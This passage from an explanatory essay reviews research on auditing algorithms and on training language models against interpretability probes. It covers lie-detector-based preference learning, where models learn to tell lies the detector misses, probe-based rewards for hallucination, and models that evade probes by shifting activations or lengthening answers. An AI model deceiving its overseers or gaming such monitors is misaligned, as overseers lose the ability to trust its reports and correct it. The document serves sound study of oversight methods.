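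Blattner and colleagues say that the lender and the regulator both prefer the complex model with an explanation to the simple one. In the recession test, the lender's preference depends on who chooses the simple model. With its 20 percent weight, the lender's overall error is 0.131 with the complex model and targeted explanation, 0.142 with a simple model chosen by the regulator, and 0.123 with a simple model it chooses itself.

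### What an audit tool should reveal

Interpretability tools describe what goes on inside a neural network, and researchers often score them by how much of the network's activity or behaviour they reproduce. By that standard, the summary based on past default would score 86 percent and the one based on the credit line 14 percent, even though the first would be useless to the regulator. A better test is whether someone using the tool can distinguish two models that differ only in the way that worries the regulator.

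*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) describes three lending rules: a risky one, a conservative one, and an imprecise one that adds pointless noise to its decisions. Suppose the regulator's tool can only sort the rules into two groups. A tool that sorts them by overall behaviour may put the risky and conservative rules together, because they resemble each other more than either resembles the imprecise one. But the lender is tempted by the risky rule, not the imprecise one, so the regulator needs a tool that separates the risky rule from the other two, even if it can't tell those two apart.

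The credit-card results limit how far this applies. A general explanation provided most of the benefit in both tests, because the facts that predict default overlap with the facts the two sides disagree about. A developer who can't build a targeted tool may still learn a good deal from a general one, but she can't use the share of the model it explains to infer how much.

### When the regulator doesn't know where to look

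To choose a targeted explanation, the regulator has to know roughly where she and the lender differ. Suppose she knows they differ by 20 points over one of the two variables in the loan example, but not which. If she checks past default and the disagreement is over the credit line, her average squared error is 64. The opposite mistake gives an error of 100, which is larger because past default divides the applicants more evenly. She should check the credit line only if she is more than 61 percent sure the disagreement is there.

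When the regulator knows less than that, a general explanation can be the best choice. If she thinks the lender may have misjudged every variable's effect by the same unknown percentage, the largest disagreements are likely to involve the variables that matter most to the scores, which are the ones a general explanation covers.

She could also keep her choice of summary secret until the lender has submitted its model, and fine the lender if the coefficients are wrong. The lender would then have to consider every summary she might pick, much as Border and Sobel's agents have to consider an audit they can't predict. Blattner and colleagues' regulator can't do this, because she has no power to impose fines and announces her conditions first.

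Wider testing is another possibility. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) draws on statistical methods that check a whole class of subgroups instead of one chosen in advance. But testing can't remove the risk from situations it leaves out. The paper uses an earlier result that regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, is at least half the untested share of real use. If tests cover 90 percent of real use, regret is at least 5 percent.

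Results can reveal a problem even when nobody guessed its source. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) proposes auditing investment algorithms by their regret, and finds that a principal can bound this regret using only the allocations and realised costs, without knowing the agent's type. The principal still has to know what counts as a good result, and she gets the figures only after the algorithm has made its decisions.

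Gillis and colleagues compare inspection with penalties for bad results. In their example, the lender always prefers the risky rule, while the regulator wants the conservative one whenever the training data show that a downturn is certain. Without regulation, the regulator's average payoff is 2 and the lender's is 4. If she punishes every bad result severely, the lender always uses the conservative rule, so her payoff is still 2 and the lender's falls to 2.5. If she inspects the rule before the lender uses it, she gets 2.75 minus the cost of inspection, and the lender gets 3.75.

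She can do better still by inspecting only when the lender has used the risky rule and a downturn has followed. The threat works equally well, and she pays for an inspection only a quarter of the time, much as the lender in the debt contract pays for an audit only after a low report. Waiting is a poor policy, though, if the first bad result could be a disaster. A milder penalty would also have produced the right behaviour in this example without any inspection, but she would have had to get its size right.

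### When the model itself is the agent

Blattner and colleagues point out that a designer worried about bias can use the same approach on her own algorithm, treating the algorithm as the agent. The advice to look where interests diverge still applies, but two of the model's assumptions become doubtful.

One assumption is that the agent does not manipulate the part of the model that the summary leaves unexplained. Suppose the regulator requires people with a credit line to have an average score of 72, half of them have a past default, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 70. A lender that wants accurate scores will give 82 to those without a past default and 62 to those with one, so it approves half of them. A lender that wants to approve as many of them as possible could give them all 72. The summary would be the same, but the people the regulator most wanted the lender to turn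 down would get loans. A language model trained for reward is often closer to the second lender, because training favours any way of earning the reward that satisfies the check.

The other assumption is that the regulator knows what data the function will be used on. Her averages describe the lender's applicants and may not hold for anyone else. People can send a language model almost anything, so a summary of its behaviour on test prompts may not describe its behaviour on unusual ones. Its input also isn't a list of named variables, so a developer may find it easier to adapt the stress tests that Gillis and colleagues discuss, in which the regulator runs the algorithm on selected cases. The researchers suggest that these tests work better when the disagreement is over a few complicated examples than when it is over a few variables.

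A developer can also ask a language model to explain its decisions, but she then relies on the model for the explanation, whereas the regulator computes hers from the lender's scores. *Pando* (2026) tests interpretability methods on models with planted decision rules. Some of the models learn to give a true reason for each decision, some give no reason and some give a false one. If questioning a model reveals enough about its rule, access to its internals can't improve an evaluator's predictions of what it will do. A tool may therefore seem to uncover the rule in an honest model while adding nothing to what questioning reveals. A developer who wants to detect deception should test the tool on models that give false reasons.

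## A lie detector that decides which answers get expensive review

A developer who trains a model on reviewers' choices needs people who can tell a truthful answer from a plausible lie. Experts can do this, but she can't afford to have them read every answer. Cheaper reviewers may well prefer the lie, because it often sounds better. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a compromise they call Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD. A probe scores every answer, an expert reviews the ones it flags, and a cheaper reviewer handles the rest.

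The lender in a debt contract also audits only some reports, but chooses them based on what the borrower reports. SOLiD uses the model's activations to choose which answers get expensive review, so one answer can get it while another that looks equally good to a cheap reviewer does not.

### From a flag to a training label

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations. In each one, the prompt gives an AI assistant several facts, including an awkward one, and a user asks a question that touches on it. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The dataset includes a truthful answer that admits the fault and a deceptive one that claims everything is normal. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the prompt, whatever the model intended.

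The probe is a logistic regression on the activations in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the answer. Cundy and Gleave fitted it on the 5 percent of the dataset that they assumed experts had already labelled. The probe caught about 68 percent of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of honest answers, and about 91 percent when it wrongly flagged 1 percent. To catch more than 99 percent of lies, it had to flag more than 10 percent of honest answers.

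Simulated reviewers then chose between the two answers in each of the remaining training pairs. Cundy and Gleave gave a truthful answer 1 point, a lie that the probe missed 2 points, and a lie that it caught −1 point. The chance that a reviewer chose the lie was

e^R / (e^R + e^1),

where R is the lie's points. This works out at 73 percent for a missed lie and 12 percent for a caught one. The paper prints 5 percent for the caught lie, but that doesn't follow from the stated rewards. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used the same rewards in a follow-up study and give the figure as 12 percent.

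The probe influences training only through these choices. It reads the original model's activations, even when it scores an answer the trained model wrote. Training can therefore change which answers the model gives, but not the score the probe assigns to a particular answer.

### When honesty should pay

Suppose the probe catches every lie with the same probability t. The average lie then earns

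2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

and the truth earns 1, so honesty pays better whenever t is above 1/3. By this reckoning even a mediocre detector would do.

The threshold is slightly higher if the model learns from the reviewers' choices instead of the points. Reviewers choose the lie in 12 percent of pairs when the probe catches it and 73 percent when it doesn't, so they choose the truth in most pairs once t exceeds about 38 percent. Becker's combination of rare checks and heavy penalties wouldn't help much here, because the heaviest penalty a reviewer can give a caught lie is never to choose it, and t would still have to exceed 32 percent.

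Random checks could also provide this much deterrence. Cundy and Gleave compare the two methods for 120,000 answers, and the threshold of 1/3 means that experts would have to read 40,000 of them at random. A detector can be much cheaper when lies are uncommon. If a tenth of the answers are lies, experts have to read 3,000 to find 300 lies on which to train a probe. A probe trained on so few examples still catches 80 percent of lies and flags 5 percent of honest answers, so it sends another 15,000 answers to the experts. The total is 18,000 reviews, and the average lie earns −0.4 points. If the experts spent the same 18,000 reviews on answers picked at random, they would catch only 15 percent of lies, and the average lie would earn 1.55. (Cundy and Gleave print other values for random checking, which don't follow from their own formula, but the correct ones support the same conclusions.)

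The detector's advantage over random checks disappears when lies are common. In the main experiment, half of the answers are lies, and a detector with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent would require 54,600 expert reviews, including those used to train it. Random checks could deter lying with about 15,000 fewer reviews.

Comparing the two methods' costs leaves out that a probe catches some lies almost every time and others almost never. A random check catches every lie with the same probability, so the threshold of 1/3 applies to it exactly.

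### What the trained models did

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these choices in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model directly on the fixed pairs of answers. It is off-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it didn't write itself. The on-policy method, GRPO, first uses the pairs to train a reward model, which predicts what reviewers would choose. The model being trained then writes eight answers to each question and learns from the reward model's scores. Rad and colleagues also had the model write several answers to each question, but they used an automatic checker to score them.

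Cundy and Gleave closely examined three of the resulting models, using 100 test questions. The two middle columns below follow from the rewards if we assume the probe catches all lies at the same rate.

| Method | Lies caught during labelling | Average reward for a lie | Pairs in which reviewers choose the lie | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
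| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

The truth earns 1 point, so the simple rule predicts honest models in all three rows, but it is badly wrong about the first row. Before this training, the model gave deceptive answers to about 22 percent of the test questions. GRPO with the weaker detector therefore made it far less honest, while the other two runs made it somewhat more honest.

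Across all the runs, models trained with GRPO gave deceptive answers more than 85 percent of the time when the detector's true positive rate was below about 70 or 75 percent, and were mostly honest when it was above 90 percent. The exact turning point is uncertain, since another passage in the paper puts it nearer 60 percent, and Cundy and Gleave expect it to differ between datasets. All of these true positive rates are well above 1/3.

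With DPO, the share of deceptive answers rose gradually as the detector got weaker, and it stayed under 25 percent at realistic detection rates. A model that lied as often as the reviewers preferred lies would show a similar rise. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO mostly learns this overall preference rather than which lies the probe misses. DPO and GRPO used the same pairs, so the gap between them must come from how they learn. DPO trains on a single lie for each question, while GRPO can compare several of the model's own answers and reinforce whichever scores best. This exploration is also why on-policy methods usually do better on ordinary tasks, so a developer who switches to DPO for safety may have to accept a less useful model.

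### Why catching most lies was not enough

Training acts on each answer separately, which the simple rule overlooks by treating lying as one behaviour. Lies that the probe misses receive more reward than the truth, so training makes them more common while making the lies it catches rarer. The probe then catches a smaller share of the model's lies, just as the judge with a single flaw made more mistakes once training favoured the phrase that fooled it.

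A KL penalty slows this down. It subtracts points from the reward as the model moves away from a reference model, which here is a version that has already had some training on the preferred answers. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model and R(y) is its reward.

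If 80 percent of a reference model's answers are honest, 15 percent are lies that the probe would catch, and 5 percent are lies that it would miss, then the probe catches three-quarters of the lies and the average lie earns −0.25. The formula gives a different answer from the simple rule, under which that average makes honesty easily the better choice.

| | Truthful | Lies the probe catches | Lies the probe misses | Share of lies caught |
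|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| β = 1 | 84% | 2% | 14% | 13% |
| β = 0.5 | 68% | 0.2% | 32% | 0.7% |
| β = 0.25 | 23% | Almost none | 77% | Almost none |

With a heavy penalty, the model becomes slightly more honest, because most of its old lies disappear and the lies that the probe misses can't increase much. With a light penalty, the model mostly tells lies that the probe misses. These values of β don't carry over to Cundy and Gleave's experiments, where the reward model could only partly tell missed lies from caught ones, but the pattern is the same. When the detector caught about 68 percent of lies, a β below 0.05 gave about 90 percent undetected lies, and deception fell steeply as β rose. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 91 percent, and it made no clear difference with DPO.

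As long as β is small enough, the formula favours lying at any detection rate below 100 percent. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best policy under SOLiD is still to tell lies that the detector misses. A very accurate detector still works because it leaves the reward model with too few missed lies to learn from. The training set has 58,500 pairs. A detector that catches 57 percent of lies leaves about 25,000 that earned 2 points, while one that catches 95 percent leaves about 2,900, among many more caught lies that earned −1.

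Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation with a second reward model, trained on the actual points instead of the reviewers' choices. When the detector caught 88 percent of lies, this reward model identified about 35 percent of the lies the detector missed, and about 25 percent of the trained model's answers were deceptive. When the detector caught 70 percent, the reward model identified about 55 percent of the missed lies, and about 90 percent of the answers were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest improvement in identifying missed lies could alone explain such a large increase in deception. But it may be enough, because a small difference in reward has an exponential effect on the odds in the formula. At their usual β of 0.1, an extra 0.3 points makes an answer 20 times as likely relative to the others.

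GRPO also needed a better detector to produce honest models with the second reward model than with the ordinary one. In SOLiD, the detector's mistakes mean that some labels reward lying. A reward model that predicts its labels more accurately therefore reproduces more of those mistakes, although greater accuracy is usually desirable.

Hollinsworth and colleagues show how much the catch rate can depend on the kind of lie. They had models produce deceptive answers, most of them in response to an added instruction to deceive, and then separated out the lies told without any such instruction. The detector caught almost all the instructed lies, but it caught only 9 percent of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2 percent of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Spontaneous lies made up about 9 percent of the smaller model's lies. If a detector caught 98 percent of the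 instructed lies and 9 percent of the spontaneous ones, it would catch 90 percent of that model's lies overall. But a model that told only spontaneous lies would be caught 9 percent of the time, and each lie would earn an average of 1.73 points.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Several disclosed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did, so some may hardly count as lies. Still, developers worry most about the lies a model tells without being asked, and they can learn little about how well the detector catches those from a detection rate measured mainly on instructed lies.

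A developer has some protection if she keeps part of her inspection out of training. After GRPO with the detector that caught 57 percent of lies, nearly all the model's answers scored below the threshold that Cundy and Gleave had used for labelling, but many still scored much higher than honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend separate monitoring that isn't used for labelling, so that a developer can check whether the model has adapted to the detector during training.

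### Larger models

Larger models could make SOLiD safer or more dangerous. Probes tend to separate lies from honest answers better in larger models, which raises the share of lies they catch. But a larger reward model learns more from each example, so it may need fewer missed lies to learn which ones get the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO and saw no clear trend with size.

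Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the test to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They used a method closely related to GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference. With a detector that caught 99 percent of lies, undetected deception fell from 34 percent of answers at 1 billion parameters to 14 percent at 405 billion. They ran the largest model only once at each setting, but the downward trend holds without it whenever the detector catches at least 80 percent of lies. At lower detection rates, the trend is weak for Llama and absent for Qwen.

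Two differences explain why the remaining 14 percent is so high when the detector catches 99 percent of lies. First, the figures use different thresholds. To compare all the models in the same way, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if the probe scored it above 0.999, but a detector set to catch 99 percent of lies also flags many with lower scores. Second, the 99 percent was measured on lies in the dataset, and the 14 percent on answers that the trained models wrote.

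The audit doesn't account for the whole improvement from 34 to 14 percent. Before any training on DolusChat, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80 percent of the time, partly because they made up details, while the largest did so less than 20 percent of the time. The KL penalty keeps a model close to where it started, so models that were more honest before training remain more honest after it. In most of the experiments, the reference model's rate of undetected deception predicted the final rate about as strongly as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. That preference grew with model size at detection rates of 80 percent or less, but the larger models' more honest starting points made up for it.

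Using a larger model did not make up for a weak detector either. In a version of the experiment that used training pairs written by the models themselves, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with a detector that caught 60 percent of lies gave deceptive answers to 78 percent of the test questions.

How well these results apply to the most advanced models depends partly on how far training moves those models. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using lighter and lighter KL penalties. Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed each model to move 0.15 (measured as KL divergence), twice the 0.075 reported for the final training run of Olmo 3, an open model. They say the most aggressive training may go further, and they didn't test models that reason at length before answering.

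### Doing without the experts

Expert reviews are the largest running cost of SOLiD. Cundy and Gleave also tried a variant, SOLiD-Defer, which gives −1 point to any answer the detector flags, without a review. If there are 60,000 lies and 60,000 honest answers, and the detector catches 80 percent of the lies and flags 1 percent of the honest answers, this saves 48,600 expert reviews.

SOLiD-Defer also changes the effect of a false positive. In ordinary SOLiD, the developer pays for an unnecessary review, but the expert still gives the honest answer its proper reward. SOLiD-Defer gives that answer the same −1 as a caught lie, so training discourages it.

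In Cundy and Gleave's early tests, SOLiD-Defer produced mostly honest models when the detector caught 80 to 90 percent of lies. Above 90 percent, deception rose again, and one model trained at 95 percent lied much more than the rest. They suggested that false positives, which become more common at these settings, might have helped the reward model learn how the detector behaves.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this rise. In their tests, SOLiD-Defer did about as well as the full method. At detection rates of 90 percent or more, both ended with roughly 10 to 20 percent undetected deception. Even a detector that flagged about half of all honest answers made little difference.

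The rewards help to explain why so many false positives did so little harm. False positives make the labels noisier, but on average the labels still favour honesty. If the probe flags both answers in a pair, both get −1 and the reviewer is equally likely to choose either. If it flags only the lie, the reviewer chooses the truth 88 percent of the time. Assuming the probe's errors on the two answers are independent, reviewers using a detector that catches 99 percent of lies and flags half of honest answers would therefore choose the truth in about 69 percent of pairs, compared with 87 percent if experts corrected the mistakes.

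In a summary of their study, Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend SOLiD-Defer only when false positives are rare, because it may stop matching the full method when they are common. The caution seems sensible, since DolusChat measures honesty, not usefulness. If the probe tends to flag a certain kind of good answer, training will push the model away from such answers, and a test of honesty alone won't show the loss.

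### A detector trained on different data

In the results so far, the detector was trained on the same sort of conversations that it later classified. Labelled lies are scarce, so a developer may have to train it on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated this with two other datasets. MASK has 1,000 examples in which the prompt pressures a model to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts has 612 simple statements, half of them false.

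They set each detector's threshold so that it would still catch 90 percent of the lies in DolusChat. The trained models were about as honest as before, but the detectors flagged many more honest answers. The table shows the effect on reviewers. Its last column assumes 100 lies for every 1,000 honest answers, so experts also have to review the 90 lies the detector catches.

| Model and detector's training data | Honest answers flagged | Reviews per 1,000 honest answers | Total reviews with 100 lies added |
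|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DolusChat | 0.3% | 3 | 93 |
| Llama, MASK | 3.7% | 37 | 127 |
| Llama, TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 140 | 230 |
| Qwen, DolusChat | 1.9% | 19 | 109 |
| Qwen, MASK | 43% to 67% | 430 to 670 | 520 to 760 |

The figures of 3 and 430 reviews come from different model families, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training data. Within each family, changing the detector's training data multiplied unnecessary reviews by 12 to 47 for Llama and by 23 to 35 for Qwen. The number of reviews for Llama is still affordable. For Qwen, only 12 to 17 percent of flagged answers would be lies, compared with 83 percent when the detector was trained on DolusChat.

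Changing who wrote the answers also caused trouble. Advanced commercial models wrote the answers in DolusChat, which tend to be short. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on those answers and tested it on ones written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model itself. When set to catch a high share of lies, the detector also flagged more than half of the honest answers. Adding the model's own answers to the training data largely solved the problem. The researchers advise developers to spend money on varied and representative training examples before scale, and to match those examples to the answers the detector will judge.

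If a developer can't do that, random checks become attractive again. She would have to send experts about 420 randomly chosen answers out of 1,100 for reviewers to choose the truth as often as the lie, which is fewer than the 520 to 760 that the Qwen detector would send. The detector would catch a much larger share of the lies in the dataset, but its catch rate, unlike that of random checks, can fall as training changes which lies the model tells.

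## Internal features used directly as a reward

A developer who trusts a probe enough can use its score as the reward, without reviewers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tried this on hallucinations, the false claims that language models invent and present as fact. An outside grader is expensive because checking such a claim usually takes a web search, and a long answer can contain dozens of claims. The researchers call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards, where a feature is a property, such as whether a claim is true, that a probe can read from a model's activations.

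### From a claim to a reward

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, on about 20,000 questions about people, science, medicine, law and similar subjects. Before training, they collected the model's answers, which contained about 65 checkable claims each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, checked about 5 million of these claims with web search and judged 23 percent of them unsupported.

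Four probes learned to imitate Gemini's verdicts. The first finds the claims in an answer. The second estimates the chance that each claim is invented, and if that chance is at least 70 percent, the model is prompted again to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The last two score these responses, one for retractions and one for corrections. In one answer, the trained model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. The Commission actually blocked the deal in 2019, and the model retracted the claim, saying it wasn't aware of any such blocked purchase in 2005.

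The probe that judges claims had an area under the curve of 0.94, so it ranked an invented claim above a supported one about 94 percent of the time. The other probes each had an area of 0.88.

A correction earns its probe's estimate of the chance that it fixed the error, up to 0.95. A retraction earns at most about 0.62, because it is less useful to the reader. The original Gemma model also checks each response, and an unreadable one loses 0.2 points while a vague one earns nothing. Retractions are easier to get right, and the model learned them first. After 60 steps, it properly retracted half of the invented claims that the probes had caught but corrected only 3 percent. The reward also includes a deduction for retractions, which grows while they make up more than 40 percent of responses. By step 360, the model corrected 17 percent of the caught claims and retracted 36 percent.

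A reward for fixing mistakes could train a model to make more of them. This reward avoids that problem because training compares 32 responses to the same false claim and reinforces the better ones, so the model gets no reward for writing the claim itself.

### Why the probes read a frozen copy

During training, the model being trained writes the text, but the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes that text. Let h₀(x) be the frozen copy's activations on a text x, h_θ(x) the trained model's activations on the same text, and f the probe. The reward is then

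f(h₀(x)), not f(h_θ(x)).

If the probe read the model being trained, training could raise the reward either by improving the model's corrections or by changing how the model processes a bad correction, so that its activations resemble those of a good one. With the frozen copy, a given text always gets the same score, so training can raise the reward only by changing what the model writes.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the probes read the model being trained rather than a frozen copy, and the training algorithm could calculate exactly which changes in the activations would lower the probes' scores. When the probes stayed fixed, training quickly shifted the activations to ones the probes classified as harmless, but the models still gave harmful answers. When the researchers kept refitting the probes to the changing model, harmful answers became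 much rarer. One model that had lost its ability to refuse now answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". Goodfire's probes were also fixed, but they read a frozen model.

A frozen copy can still misjudge what it reads. In one example from Prasad and colleagues, a correction that failed to fix the error earned 0.785. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector also read the original model, and training with a weak version of it still produced a model that mostly lied. Freezing the copy prevents a model from faking a good score by changing the internals being read, but doesn't make it any harder to fake one by writing text that the copy misjudges.

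A model can evade a probe just by writing more. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models easily evaded simple probes, which averaged the activations or read only the last token, as their responses grew longer during training. A probe that learned which parts of a response to focus on handled longer responses better. Goodfire's probes are of this kind.

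Training can also favour a narrow range of text that the probe scores highly. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy in the same way to train a model that writes practice problems for another model, the solver. A problem counted as good if the solver could solve it in one to three of eight attempts, which the probe predicted without running the solver. When the researchers ran the solver to check, the share of good programming puzzles had risen from 10.1 to 20.0 percent for the smaller of two solvers, but the problems had also drifted towards a single topic. Using the lowest score from several probes reduced the drift, and the share of good problems was still 86 percent higher than before training.

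### How much of the gain came from training

Goodfire's full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent on 999 held-out questions. It includes the trained model and the probes, which keep running after training. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 responses. The system decides by majority vote whether to retract or correct the claim, then uses the reward probes to pick the best response of that kind. It inserts this response into the answer, and the model continues from there.

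The table divides the reduction into three parts. An inserted correction can prevent later errors that build on the first, and may make the model more careful in general. The last part is the number of invented claims that the responses fixed or withdrew, minus the number of true claims they damaged.

| Set-up | Fewer inventions in the model's own writing | Fewer inventions after inserted responses | Net effect of the responses themselves | Total reduction |
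|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with probes | 0% | 26% | 5% | 31% |
| Trained model, responses kept separate | 10% | 0% | 21% | 31% |
| Trained model, responses inserted | 10% | 35% | 12% | 57% |
| Trained model, best of 32 responses inserted | 10% | 35% | 13% | 58% |

If a developer releases the trained model without the probes, it hallucinates only 10 percent less than the original, making about 15.8 invented claims per answer instead of 17.5. Using the probes with the original model reduces hallucinations by 31 percent without any training. Training adds about 26 percentage points to that reduction with a single response to each flagged claim, and choosing among 32 responses adds about one more.

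Even that 10 percent is a side effect, since the reward scored only the model's responses to flagged claims, not its original answers. The model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve the 10 percent by saying less. Its scores on standard tests changed little. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2, on a test of general knowledge.

### Did the model exploit the reward?

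Gemini's verdicts provide a check on the probes, which supplied the rewards during training. By those verdicts, the share of caught inventions that the model properly retracted or corrected rose from 17 to 52 percent, so the improvement also appeared outside the probes' scores. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data. If it consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong correction, the probes will have learned to accept it too, and this check won't reveal the problem. Prasad and colleagues also checked more than 500 examples by hand.

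The probes still worked well after training. When the reward probes chose the best of 32 responses, about 55 percent of the caught inventions got a proper response, whether the probes ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. The separate probes for detecting inventions, whose scores were never part of the reward, caught 61 percent of inventions in the trained model's ordinary answers, compared with 62 percent in the original model's. With responses inserted into the text, the share fell from 62 to 56 percent.

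Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe, though they add that more training might change this. They report no comparison run in which the reward probes read the trained model's own activations, so it is hard to say how much the frozen copy contributed to this result. A KL penalty and the checks for readable text also limited what the model could do.

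The full results show one failure that follows directly from the reward. The probes sometimes flag a true claim, which the model should then maintain. But maintaining it earns 0, while a clear correction earns at least 0.1, however low its probe scores it. The correction and retraction probes can't be relied on to discourage the model from abandoning true claims, because they were trained only on responses to unsupported ones. The model maintained 29 to 44 percent of wrongly flagged claims before training and almost none afterwards.

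This affected about one true claim per answer, while the probes caught about five invented ones. Prasad and colleagues subtract this damage when calculating their total. Without that subtraction, the figure in the second-to-last column of the table's bottom row would be about 18 percent instead of 13. A single mistaken retraction can also disrupt the rest of an answer. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model said it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written. Breakdowns like this occurred in about 3 percent of answers.

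A developer could fix the incentive by having Gemini check a sample of the flagged claims that the model defends, and rewarding the model for those that are true. These checks would bring back some of the expense that the probes were meant to avoid.

### The price of a reward

Each training step needed 32,768 scored responses. At $35 per thousand searches, Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone for the first 300 steps. The probes took 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each, which cost about $3,818, or one-ninetieth as much. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the work, gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for the whole run.

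This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price per search, this would cost about $58,000. On this estimate, a developer's first 300 steps would cost between a fifth and a sixth as much as with Gemini, rather than a ninetieth. The developer pays for the labels only once, though, so the saving grows with longer training or if the probes are reused.

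In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward probe on a frozen judge model needed only 500 labelled responses, which cost about $2.43.

Asking the model to grade itself is an even simpler way to avoid an outside grader. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim. Selecting among them with the reward probes produced a proper response to 34 percent of the flagged claims that were fabricated. Selecting by Gemma's own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, produced 22 percent, not much better than the 17 percent from a single response. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings made the model hallucinate more. The activations evidently contained information about a correction's quality that was missing from Gemma's ratings.

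### A robot that scored higher without doing better

A 2026 robotics study, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, found no such benefit. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.) The researchers studied Octo-Base, a robot-control model, in a simulator. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into many features without needing labels. Some of these features tracked the task and its stages, and were associated with success in a small pilot.

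The researchers then generated several possible movement sequences at a time and had the robot carry out the one with the highest feature score. This raised the internal reward far above what random choices achieved, but the robot completed the task in only one of four trials, the same as with random choices. Octo-Base on its own succeeded in all four, and a sampling procedure that the researchers wrote succeeded in three.

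Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate. Random choices did just as badly, so the drop from four successes to one may have come from how the robot switched between sequences, not from the features. Still, a large increase in the internal reward brought no visible improvement.

The robot study involved no training, so the closest comparison is with the original Gemma, whose success rate doubled when the reward probes were used to choose among 256 responses. One likely reason for the difference is that Goodfire's reward probes were trained on more than 600,000 graded attempts at the task they were used to reward, while the robot's features had only been linked to success in a small pilot.

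The tasks also differ. The accuracy of a correction depends on text the frozen copy has just read, while whether a movement helps a robot depends on what happens next. A feature that is active when a gripper closes around a cup might be a good sign in ordinary runs, but a robot that chose movements to activate it could close the gripper too early.

A developer can limit this risk by combining the internal score with a measure of the result. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses both a penalty from an internal hallucination detector and a score for how closely the answer matches a reference answer. A response that evades the detector but gives the wrong answer still loses reward.

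### From invented facts to deliberate lies

Goodfire's result is weak evidence that the method would work against deliberate deception, because the reward favoured a false correction only if the probe misread it. In SOLiD, reviewers preferred lies that the detector missed, so a model that found such lies got more reward than one that told the truth. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, similarly argues in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* that training tends to find the easiest solution. A detector may therefore work well when honest behaviour is easy to learn and fail when the rest of the reward favours something else. The robot study is even less informative about deception, since its controller makes no statements that could be lies.

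Gemini could also label invented claims by looking them up, but a search can't establish whether a model believed what it said.

The frozen copy has a drawback here too, because it shows how the original model interprets a text, not why the trained model wrote it. If training gave the model a new reason to mislead people, the frozen copy could pick up that reason only from whatever showed in the text. To look for it directly, a developer has to read the trained model's own activations. But if she rewards the model based on what she finds there, training can change the activations without changing the behaviour.

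If a developer trains against a detector and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, she can't easily tell whether it is gone or hidden. For this reason, some researchers want to keep interpretability tools out of training and use them only as a final test. Nanda takes the concern seriously but thinks researchers should find out how much damage training against detectors does. Other tools may still work after one kind of probe fails, and he doesn't yet trust any lie detector enough to rely on it as a final test.

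Nanda worries more about refitting probes during training, which he expects would eventually produce models that no probe can read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, however, found that after training against continually refitted probes, a new probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as in the original model. The experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and the result may not hold under much longer training.

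## Penalties on a model's written reasoning

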